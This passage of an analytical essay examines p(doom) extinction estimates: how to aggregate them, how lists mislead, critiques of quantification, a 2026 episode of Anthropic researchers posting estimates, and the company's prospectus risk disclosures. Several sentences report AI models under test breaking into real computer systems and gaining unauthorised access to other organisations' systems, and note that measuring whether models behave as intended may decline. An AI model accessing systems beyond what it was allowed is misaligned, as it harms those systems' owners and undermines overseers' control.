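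The arithmetic mean of the probabilities suits someone who thinks one of the four people is right but has no idea which. If all four learn a fact that doubles their odds, the geometric mean of the odds doubles too, while the odds implied by the arithmetic mean don't. Forecasters disagree about which to use, and the choice matters a lot when someone in the group is very sure.

| The three colleagues say | Arithmetic mean with his 50% | Geometric mean of odds with his 50% |
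|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 16% | 10% |
| 5%, 5%, 0.01% | 15% | 2% |
| 5%, 5%, 99.999% | 40% | 80% |

The 99.999% is there because Hinton attributed that figure to Eliezer Yudkowsky earlier in the METR session. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, corrects him and calls that much confidence insane. Hinton probably did no arithmetic, but if his acquaintances average 5%, 10–20% implies that he gives his own 50% between a ninth and a third of the total weight, which is modest for someone with his record in the field.

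Both of his numbers can therefore be sincere, with the higher one describing how the matter looks to him and the lower one what a person should conclude after hearing everyone. A less flattering explanation is that he shades his figure towards the consensus to protect his reputation, as some economists do. Both motives lead to the same public number, but only a person who truly defers to his colleagues will plan his own life around it. Hinton's remark that he "actually" thinks the risk is higher suggests that he had not deferred completely. But it seems unlikely that he was trying to hide his belief, since he gave the higher figure, and his reason for not using it, in a public recording.

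Adjusted estimates become misleading when people collect them. If all four people in the first row of the table published their arithmetic means, a journalist would find four experts who agree on 16%, and nobody would learn that one leans towards 50% and the others towards 5%. A fifth expert who averaged her own impression with the published figures would be counting the same opinions several times. Experts would do better to publish both numbers, as Hinton did, or at least to say which one they are giving.

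His two June 2024 figures also seem to clash. He gave 50-50 odds that AI would outsmart people and a more than 50% chance that it would deliberately get rid of humanity. An AI would presumably have to outsmart people before it could get rid of them, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Different deadlines could explain the gap, or he may have been speaking loosely both times, as people do when they turn a strong feeling that something is likely into a percentage.

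### The same column for different questions

Lists of p(doom) figures usually print a name, a percentage and perhaps a short note. PauseAI warns that the people on its list use different definitions and often give no time limit. The table below adds what is known about some of the most famous estimates. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Victoria Krakovna is a researcher at Google DeepMind.

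| Speaker and figure | Event | Time limit | Condition | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None given | None given | Press report, April 2024 |
| Hinton, 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None given | BBC interview, September 2026 |
| Musk, 10–20% | AI takes over | None given | None given | Hinton's account of Musk's view, April 2025 |
| Krakovna, 20% | Krakovna herself dies from AI | 2100 | None given | Interview, 2023 |
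| Amodei, 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given | Public remark, September 2025 |
| Christiano, 20% | Most humans die | Ten years after powerful AI | Somebody builds powerful AI | Written estimate, 2023 |
| Christiano, 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Somebody builds powerful AI | Written estimate, 2023 |
| Irving, 50% | AI kills everyone | None given | Somebody builds smarter-than-human AI | Public statement, October 2026 |
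| Yudkowsky, above 95% | Everyone dies | None given | Somebody builds superintelligent AI | Event and condition from the title of his book |

Hinton's 10% and Irving's 50% could come from the same view of the world, but the published figures alone don't show whether they do. If Irving thought there was a 20% chance of smarter-than-human AI within the decade, and that the catastrophe would follow quickly, his estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years would be 0.2 × 50%, or 10%. If he thought the chance of such AI was 80%, his estimate would be 40%, and the two men would really disagree.

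LeCun and Hinton, by contrast, disagree however their figures are read. LeCun's figure has no deadline, so it covers the next ten years and everything after. Extending Hinton's estimate to all future time could only raise it, so the gap between them is at least a factor of 1,000. The condition in Yudkowsky's claim doesn't reconcile his view with LeCun's either. For both to be right, the chance that anyone ever builds a superintelligent AI would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and it would be odd for LeCun to believe that, since he ran AI research at Meta.

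People can also disagree even when their figures match. Musk's 10–20% is for AI taking over, which could leave most people alive. Amodei's 25% might include a worldwide dictatorship or some other disaster that kills nobody. Krakovna gave her figure when an interviewer asked about her own death, which could happen in a disaster that the rest of humanity survived.

The *If Anyone Builds It* website describes a subtler case. One person has a high p(doom) because she thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because she thinks the world could prevent it but won't. In an invented example, both people see a 20% chance of a strict international treaty on AI. The first puts the risk at 80% with or without the treaty. The second puts it at 99% without the treaty and 4% with it, so her overall figure is also 80% (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 4%). They would look identical on a list, although only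 the second has a reason to campaign for the treaty. The website warns that if everyone mistakes the second view for the first, people may give up on preventing a disaster they could have avoided.

### How names get onto a list

A person appears on a list only if they are well known, somebody asks them for a number, and they give one. This excludes people who think the question has no useful answer and most of those who find the subject silly. Huang is an exception because he expressed his scorn as a percentage. A list can therefore make having a p(doom) look far more common among experts than it is.

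A list also depends on which people the compiler includes and which of their estimates it quotes. The *If Anyone Builds It* page quotes eleven researchers, nine of whom give figures. If we take the middle of each range and count "more than 50%" as 50%, their median is about 50%, ten times the median among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. All eleven signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so LeCun, who did not sign it, could not have been among them. The page correctly labels Hinton's figure of more than 50% as his personal estimate, but it omits the 10–20% he usually gives. Most newspapers quote only the 10–20%.

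PauseAI's list covers a wider range, from LeCun to Yudkowsky. It has 16 named people and three groups. It gives a median for one group (machine-learning researchers) and a mean for another (44 AI safety researchers surveyed in 2021). In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to the main extinction question was about three times the median.

The listed figures vary in how much thought went into them. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, appears on lists with a range of 10–90%. That entry comes from a 2023 exchange in which the interviewer offered the range as his own guess and Leike answered that he would probably give the same one. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011 and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate, but the range still circulates as his p(doom). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety,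 reported in 2023 that his figure had risen from about 20% to above 80% in two years, so even a sincere entry can go out of date quickly.

Some entries contain almost no information. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said only that the risk is above zero, which is consistent with every figure on the list except zero itself.

### Arguments over exchanging the numbers

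Yudkowsky, whose own figure is among the highest on any list, has complained that trading p(doom) figures fills a psychological role for the people who do it and conveys little about how anything works. The website for his book compares the habit to trading "baseball cards" at parties and says that people who do it lose sight of what the numbers mean. It adds that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field. Long before p(doom) became fashionable, Yudkowsky was advising people not to put numbers on judgments they had reached by non-numerical methods.

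He would rather ask people for the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction. Their answers would show something about how they expect a catastrophe to happen. An engineer who wants only better security at AI companies has a different danger in mind from one who wants a worldwide ban. But the question leaves open whose policy it is, and it treats safety as something a policy either delivers or doesn't. Nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years, though plenty of people could have said what would make an invasion less likely.

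Defenders of the numbers accept that people misuse them but think it would be absurd to discuss the danger at length without saying how large it is. Someone choosing between two ways of preventing an AI takeover needs at least a rough idea of how much each would reduce the risk. Numbers also let people catch inconsistencies, such as the apparent clash between Hinton's two figures from June 2024, which would have gone unnoticed if he had called both events "quite likely".

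In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection, that probabilities carry no authority by themselves. They argue that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence, and that governments should ask the same of anyone with a p(doom). They see only three ways to convince a sceptic.

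Estimates of the chance of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement, because forecasters have neither sufficiently similar past events to count nor a reliable theory to work from. Insurers can count past car accidents. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and thousands of small impacts, but no such theory covers technical progress and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor call the AI estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates for extinction by AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, even after months of debate.

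They also argue, using a thought experiment, that a forecaster's record on other questions cannot fill the gap. In it, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%, so she hugely overestimates very rare events. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and on those questions the 1% floor adds an average of 0.00003 to her Brier penalty. Luck on the other questions affects the scores far more, so it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably who is better.

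The trillion figure depends heavily on the set-up. Suppose both forecasters answered the same 800 questions, all about events with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1%. The cautious forecaster's answers would imply that eight of the events would happen, when about four actually would. By a rough calculation, that difference is enough to tell the two forecasters apart most of the time. Researchers can therefore measure skill at forecasting rare events if they collect enough of them. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that somebody who is good at forecasting lightning strikes and wasp stings may have no insight into AI.

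A footnote in their essay describes how an honest forecaster can report a high figure. Suppose she finds risks of 0.1%, 1% and 20% equally plausible. Under a proper scoring rule, she maximizes her expected score by reporting the mean, about 7%, although she thinks the risk is probably 1% or less. Someone who hears "7%" may assume she thinks the risk is close to 7%, when she thinks it is either much lower or much higher.

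Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that many figures are inflated for less innocent reasons. They write that in AI safety circles, claiming a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to show commitment to the cause. They set aside the possible reasons for underestimates because, they argue, people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That rule may be reasonable for deciding when a government should limit people's freedom, but it is a poor way to find out what a figure represents.

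Narayanan and Kapoor also overreach when they turn to policy. They claim that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but one reader replied that they can't know either of these things if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the danger turned out to be negligible. The reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the danger turned out to be large.

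Another reader pointed out that a p(doom) usually includes a guess about what people will do to prevent the catastrophe. If astronomers spotted a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure a rocket could deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but someone would still have to launch the rocket. Astronomers could at least calculate the risk if people did nothing, whereas AI has no such baseline because people build the danger and the safeguards together. A low p(doom) may therefore come from someone who thinks AI is harmless, or from someone who thinks it is very dangerous and expects governments to act in time.

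Lina Khan's 15%, which she offered as a sign of optimism, is the case that best separates the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as evidence against quantification, because people interpret the same number so differently, and say that her figure is about a thousand times higher than one they would call optimistic. But this difference became visible because she gave a number. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, her listeners would have assumed that she meant what they would have meant. Hinton's "not inconceivable" in 2023 had the same weakness, since a person at 1% and a person at 40% could both have said it.

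A probability is most useful when it comes with the estimates behind it. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%. His reasons included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI systems or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. These multiply to at least 25%, so he must have made some further allowance. But readers can still see where they disagree and adjust his answer, which they couldn't do with only a 20% on a list. Someone who now considers human-level AI within the decade almost certain, and accepts the rest of Bengio's reasoning, should double his answer to about 40%.

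## The "more than 10%" statement of September 2026 and Anthropic's share prospectus

In September 2026, the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton about the 10% figure that Evan Hubinger had posted on X the evening before. Hubinger was working at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Seven weeks later, Anthropic had to describe the same danger in its share prospectus, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits. We can therefore compare what an employee wrote voluntarily with what his employer wrote under legal liability.

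### The posts of 8 September

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into real computer systems. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

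On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on training AI models, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. On X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

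Hubinger replied the same evening that Coxon was correct, and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a plan for ensuring that an AI far more capable than people behaves as intended. He also wrote that present models posed little risk and that AI that improves itself worried him. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted in a personal capacity that senior employees tend to be the most concerned. Joe Benton, a third safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

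Coxon's post passed 110 million views in about a day and, according to Forlini (2026), had more than 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). The company later defended its safeguards and said that its safety work was one reason it supported industry-wide ways to slow the release of more powerful systems (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*), but it did not commit to a probability in this reply.

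### Four explanations for Hubinger's post

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that most commentators treated the post as either a terrible gaffe or fear marketing before a share sale that might value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Hubinger may instead have been sincerely warning the public or putting pressure on his employer, and each of these four explanations leads to different predictions.

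| Explanation | Timing | Audience | Wording | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | After new signs of danger | Anyone who might act on it | Includes facts that embarrass his own side | He accepts some cost |
| Communications blunder | Unplanned | People in the field | Insiders' shorthand | He didn't foresee it |
| Marketing | Shortly before the share sale | Investors and customers | Frightening about AI, flattering about the company | None, or a higher share price repays it |
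| Pressure on his employer | When bad publicity would hurt most | Managers, colleagues and regulators | Says what the company should change | He risks his job |

The timing of the statement is the least useful clue to its motive. The summer's break-ins had given researchers new reasons to worry, and the share sale was weeks away, so the date fits a warning, a marketing campaign and an attempt at pressure equally well. Hubinger didn't choose the date, because he was replying to Coxon. If Coxon had been trying to profit from a higher valuation, he would have waited to resign. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

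The enormous audience is not evidence of a plan either. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million. Anyone planning a stunt in September would have expected an audience of about this size. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon reached so many more people partly because Americans had turned against AI companies' data centres earlier in the year. The cause may also have been what Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

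There is a reasonable case for the marketing explanation. A machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful, and investors like powerful products. Critics also accuse AI companies of inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) accepts that talk of doom has long helped Anthropic stand out, but argues that no bank handling a share sale would want this headline. American law also limits how a company may promote its shares at this stage, and Anthropic's cautious June announcement gave no price and said it was not an offer. The admission that there was no plan is also poor advertising for a company that sells itself on safety.

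A weaker version of the marketing explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, seems right to me. Anthropic's reputation for taking extinction seriously attracts people who do the same, as it attracted Coxon. Some of them will eventually say publicly what they think, and the company may profit from the attention.

The blunder explanation fits the wording of Hubinger's post well. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) remarks on the post's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark". Researchers who discuss such percentages over lunch may forget how they sound to everybody else. But someone who makes this kind of blunder is telling the wrong people what he thinks, so it gives no reason to doubt that Hubinger believes his number.

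Coxon was more clearly putting pressure on an employer than Hubinger was. Coxon urged researchers at AI companies to "call for different conditions", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Hubinger asked for nothing and praised his employer's efforts, though he did make it harder for Anthropic to tell investors that it had the problem under control, whether or not he meant to. If he wanted to pressure anyone, it may have been governments and rival companies, since Anthropic was already asking for an industry-wide slowdown.

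Coxon made a clear sacrifice. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he attacked that company in the same post for failing to grasp what was at stake, which weakens any suspicion that he wanted to damage its rival. Hubinger took a risk but seems to have kept his job. A month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the dispute described earlier, so the risk of speaking about safety may vary between companies. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a spoof list of risks for investors, includes the danger that Anthropic's staff will leave if it stops them from frightening everyone online. The joke is fair because a company that recruits worried people can't easily punish them for saying they are worried.

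People who doubt Hubinger's sincerity often ask why anyone with such a fear would keep building AI. According to Goedecke, many researchers expect the first laboratory to build a superintelligence to be able to stop all the others, so those who think they can build a safe one have good reason to hurry. Marks similarly cited commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon shared Hubinger's fear but left the industry, so whether someone stays or leaves is a poor guide to their p(doom).

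The evidence best fits a sincere statement by someone who gave little thought to how outsiders would hear it. I think marketing is a much less likely explanation, mainly because of the admission that there was no plan.

### What the number leaves open

Even if Hubinger was sincere, "more than 10%" gives only a lower limit on his probability. Someone who believed 11% or 60% could honestly write it. He may have chosen 10% because it was the highest number he could defend easily, or the lowest that would make people pay attention. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes a BBC report saying that he did not explain how AI would kill everyone.

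Others soon changed or ignored Hubinger's ten-year deadline. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Shendruk (2026) describes the claim as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, apparently combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's "end of the decade". Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, and if the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over that period would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. Nolan makes the opposite mistake by comparing Hubinger's figure with a median of 10% for extinction through loss of control in a 2022 survey of AI researchers. The survey question had no time limit, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming.

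He used "we" to say that he and his colleagues believe AI *could* kill everyone, but gave the percentage only as his own estimate. Someone who put the probability at 0.1% might also say that AI could kill everyone. Marks's claim that more senior people are more concerned is easier to test, because someone could survey AI company staff anonymously and compare the answers by rank. In the 2023 survey of published AI researchers, seniority made little difference to the probability they gave, but few of them worked at companies like Anthropic.

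Coxon's remark accuses AI executives of preference falsification, based on conversations he was present for. If he is right, their public statements understate their fear, whereas people who suspect hype would expect them to exaggerate it. The evidence is his memory of those conversations, after only four months at Anthropic, although three colleagues broadly supported his account. The Axios writers add that dozens of people inside AI companies had sounded more and more frightened over months of conversations with them. This supports Coxon's account a little, but those people knew they were talking to journalists and may have adjusted what they said.

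According to State of AI, Coxon also told the *Wall Street Journal* that in the most aggressive scenarios, AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. If it isn't, that will count slightly against his judgement, though he gave no probability for those scenarios.

### Critics and defenders

Bryan Cantrill and Jake Gold criticize the number as irresponsible, partly because of Hubinger and Coxon's backgrounds. Gold points out that Hubinger left university in 2019 and that Coxon had three years of research experience. He argues that neither has the broad knowledge of biology, infrastructure and government that the question requires. He contrasts them with epidemiologists during the COVID-19 pandemic, who could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. He does not object to warning people about AI and explaining how things could go wrong, only to making up a probability.

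The complaint about youth is weak. Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for half a century, found 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", and Gold's argument about missing evidence would apply just as much to him. If nobody can be an expert on extinction, a longer career doesn't help. Gold has a stronger point when he asks for an explanation of how extinction would happen, since readers could have judged the explanation for themselves.

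Shendruk argues that a figure like this gets its authority from the speaker's reputation, so people must trust the source instead of a method. She also suspects that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by distracting people from the harm AI already does, such as fraud with faked videos. The computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by Hubinger and Marks than by Coxon, because they still worked at the company.

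Harford asks what such forecasts are for. Some are small talk, like predicting who will win the Champions League. Others get attention or build a reputation, and the forecaster needn't be right. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, based his predictions on Isaac Newton's physics. The method didn't work especially well, but he advertised his successes heavily. Harford also retells the story of an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. When the king asked the astrologer to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, which saved his life. That forecast was purely strategic, and it worked because the king thought it might be sincere.

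Harford accepts that some predictions help people make decisions, but doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures does. He describes a computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether the computers would be mainframes or laptops. Even an accurate p(doom) could likewise leave people with no idea what to prepare for. This is a good objection to discussing only the number, but it is less persuasive against Hubinger, who also named the kind of AI he feared and admitted that nobody at Anthropic knew how to control it.

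Hubinger had defenders too. Axios called the warnings vague and impossible to validate, but considered it reckless not to take them seriously when they came from people who see models before the public does. State of AI thought the estimate newsworthy because Hubinger gave it under his own name, while employed, weeks before his company had to file its prospectus. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within two days.

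### What the speakers and the company gained and lost

| | Rewards | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | A huge audience and public support from former colleagues | Loss of his salary and unvested shares, and doubts about his expertise |
| Hubinger | Political influence | Accusations of irresponsibility and false authority |
| Anthropic | Publicity, and support for the industry-wide slowdown it wanted | Suspicion of fear marketing, and calls for laws against the systems it is trying to build |

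Hubinger had political influence. Gaydio, a British radio station, reported that the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

It is less clear whether the posts cost Anthropic any money. State of AI expected the public prospectus in late September, and it came out on 26 October. The date had already slipped once before Coxon resigned, so the second delay may have had nothing to do with him.

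Critics can also use Anthropic's warnings against it. Nolan reports Coxon's complaint that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first". A company that never gave warnings couldn't be accused of ignoring them, so this kind of criticism gives other companies a reason to keep quiet.

### What very low figures earn and cost

Penalties for very low figures are harder to find. Jensen Huang's "0% chance" of an AI doomsday drew ridicule from people who worry about AI, but there is no sign that it hurt him at Nvidia, where customers and shareholders presumably welcomed it. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, flatly denied that Anthropic and OpenAI can build superintelligent AI, which gave him a distinctive position in the debate. Sam Altman's "above zero" is perhaps the safest answer, since it offends hardly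 anyone.

High figures have not kept people out of powerful jobs either. Dario Amodei has given 10–25% and runs a company seeking a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, although he had published a figure of 46% in 2023. These are a few famous people, and most of them would have succeeded whatever they said about extinction. A fair comparison would follow a large number of lesser-known researchers whose careers were similar before some gave high figures and others gave low ones.

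In the long run, reputation probably favours low figures. If Hubinger's probability is only a little above 10%, he is almost 90% confident that humanity will still be alive in 2036. If it is, many people will say that he was wrong. A smaller disaster could embarrass Huang, but nobody will be left to reproach him if AI kills everyone. High figures attract attention immediately, however, so someone who cares more about next week's audience than about her standing in ten years has a reason to give one.

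### The prospectus of 26 October

Companies that want to sell shares in the United States must list the main *risk factors*, the things that could cause investors to lose money. Anthropic's list took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, a space company that also develops AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing for its own sale, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

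In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The quantum computing company Quantinuum had the second-highest count among the technology companies compared, with 50,400 words, so a company can list risks at great length without fearing extinction.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence about extinction in full. The sentence refers to concerns "both within our organization" and among outsiders that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and operate it without appropriate safeguards. Elsewhere Anthropic concedes that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete". Together, the two passages come fairly close to Hubinger's admission that there is no plan.

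The passages that journalists quote from the filing contain no probability of extinction. The filing very probably doesn't give one, since reporters who thought its risk factors the wildest in history would hardly have left out a percentage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, mentions 10–25%, but as Amodei's personal estimate.

Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both can be right, since Mills was comparing the filing with other prospectuses and Mowshowitz with the danger as he sees it. The sentence about "concerns" would be true whether a single employee was worried or Amodei thought the chance was 25%.

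State of AI had predicted in September that lawyers would describe the risk of extinction in terms of ordinary business problems such as lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation. Although the prospectus kept the reference to humanity, the lawyers mostly did this. For example, Anthropic warned that its models might advance faster than its safety measures, which could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

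### How liability affects what a company discloses

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares if the final prospectus contained a false statement about something important or left out something investors needed to know. They needn't prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

This gives a company a strong reason to mention every danger it can think of. If AI causes an accident and the share price collapses, investors who read a warning will find it harder to claim they weren't told. Leaving out extinction would have been especially risky for Anthropic after September, because a lawyer could have cited Hubinger's post and asked why his employer had ignored it.

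In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. Extinction is so large that even a small chance of it should count. Yet it is an odd risk to warn investors about, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company's profits grow by 5% a year and investors want a 10% return. They will pay 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or 20 times next year's profit. A 10% chance of extinction per decade is about 1% a year, which has much the same effect as raising the required return to 11%. Investors would then pay 1/(0.11 − 0.05), or about 16.7 times next year's profit, roughly 17% less.

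For a company worth $2 trillion, that is a loss of about $330 billion. But extinction would also destroy every other company, so the risk of it gives investors no reason to sell Anthropic's shares and buy another company's. Investors choosing between companies have more reason to worry about smaller disasters that would ruin Anthropic but not its competitors. This may be why so much of the list concerns regulation, lawsuits and insurance.

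Stating a probability would add legal risk and give the company little extra protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in such a filing can be unlawful if the company doesn't really hold it, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that make it misleading. If Anthropic had written "5%", investors could have pointed to Amodei's 10–25% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" and asked whether 5% was the company's honest opinion. If it had written "15%", they could have asked for the calculation behind it, which nobody has. In 1995, Congress gave listed companies some protection for their forecasts, but it does not apply to a company's first sale of shares. The lawyers' safest course was to report that concerns exist and leave out any number.

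I think Hubinger's post on X is better evidence of belief about extinction than the prospectus, even though the company can lose money over the prospectus. Suppose managers who privately put the chance of extinction at 20% would include the warning 95% of the time, and managers who put it at 0.01% would include it 80% of the time, on their lawyers' advice. A reader who thought the two kinds of managers equally likely should raise the probability of the first kind only from 50% to 54% after seeing the warning. Nobody required Hubinger to post anything, and a person who believed 0.01% would have had little reason to write what he did.

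Liability is also no substitute for a proper scoring rule. It can punish a company for hiding what it knew, but it doesn't reward a company for stating 10% rather than 1%. If the worst happened, no court would be left to hear a lawsuit. The warning may even help sell the shares, since Anthropic's founders tell investors in the same filing that they started the company largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers.

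The specific disclosures are more informative than the phrase about humanity, because someone could check them. Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It warned that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. According to Mowshowitz, it also told investors that its main plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Hubinger had named AI improving AI as the source of his fear.

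## Advocates who choose between an honest number and a persuasive one

In a 1989 interview about global warming with the American science magazine *Discover*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described how hard it is to warn the public about an uncertain danger. Critics have quoted a shortened version of his answer ever since as proof that scientists exaggerate on purpose.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

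Schneider reprinted the whole passage in 1996. In it, he said that scientists owe the public the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but are also human beings who want a better world, which for him meant reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. He said this required broad public support, and therefore a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he wrote, and say little about any doubts. He said that no formula could solve this "double ethical bind" and that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

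In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted the passage in APS News, the newspaper of the American Physical Society. In *Resources and Population*, Simon said he did not criticise people for sincere warnings that turned out wrong, only for knowing exaggeration, and he gave Schneider as his example. His version of the quotation began with advice to consider "stretching the truth", but Schneider had never given that advice. It also left out the duty to tell the whole truth, the ethical bind and the hope of being both effective and honest. Simon reported the mistake after the issue had gone to print, so APS News published a correction and gave Schneider space to reply.

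The invented words made Schneider seem to recommend what he had only described as a temptation. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about short interviews, in which nobody has time to give either all the caveats or all the plausible threats. He had told Simon so during a debate on Australian television months earlier.

Versions without the invented words continued to circulate. In *Google and the quote doctors* (2005), the economist John Quiggin traced one of them from a book by Bjørn Lomborg, who printed the full text in a footnote, to *The Economist*, the *Guardian* and finally the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. Some of these links are Quiggin's guesses. He remarked that the critics were doing what they accused Schneider of, by taking a statement full of "ifs, ands and buts" and keeping only the dramatic part.

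Some of Quiggin's readers thought the full text was no better. A forensic scientist wrote that hoping to be honest isn't enough, and that when he testifies in court he has to raise the limits of his own results before the other side does. A scientist who models the Sun disagreed. His papers contain every caveat about a disputed measurement, but he would happily tell a reporter that the measurement is wrong, because that is his conclusion.

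Schneider's passage blurs the difference between simplifying a conclusion and changing it. Someone who believes 20% and says "20%" without any caveats has simplified, as the solar scientist does, but saying "40%" would change the conclusion. The critics have a fair point that Schneider spoke of honesty as something to balance against effectiveness, but he didn't say that anyone should misstate a conclusion.

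His reply also suggested remedies, such as using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the caveats. He also urged scientists who give probabilities to say which are subjective and what their scientific basis is, which few people do when they state a p(doom) in an interview.

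### The temptation to inflate

The LessWrong user thebigmuscle described how an advocate might be tempted to misstate their own probability. Suppose your friend has a p(doom) of 1% and yours is 10%. You say 20%, hoping that the larger gap will bring your friend closer to what you really believe. Nobody can detect the exaggeration, because they can't check what you believe.

Suppose the friend starts at 1% and always moves to the average of his own figure and the one he hears. If the speaker honestly says 10%, he moves to 5.5%. To bring him to 10%, she has to claim 19%, since (1 + 19)/2 = 10.

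Exaggerating works only as long as the listener takes the advocate at her word. Once he learns that worried people tend to double their figures, he will halve whatever figure they give. He then treats an honest 10% as 5% and moves his own estimate only to 3%. Honest speakers lose influence as listeners discount more.

| The listener divides what he hears by | An honest 10% moves him to | Claim needed to move him to 10% |
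|---|---|---|
| 1 (he trusts it) | 5.5% | 19% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 95% |
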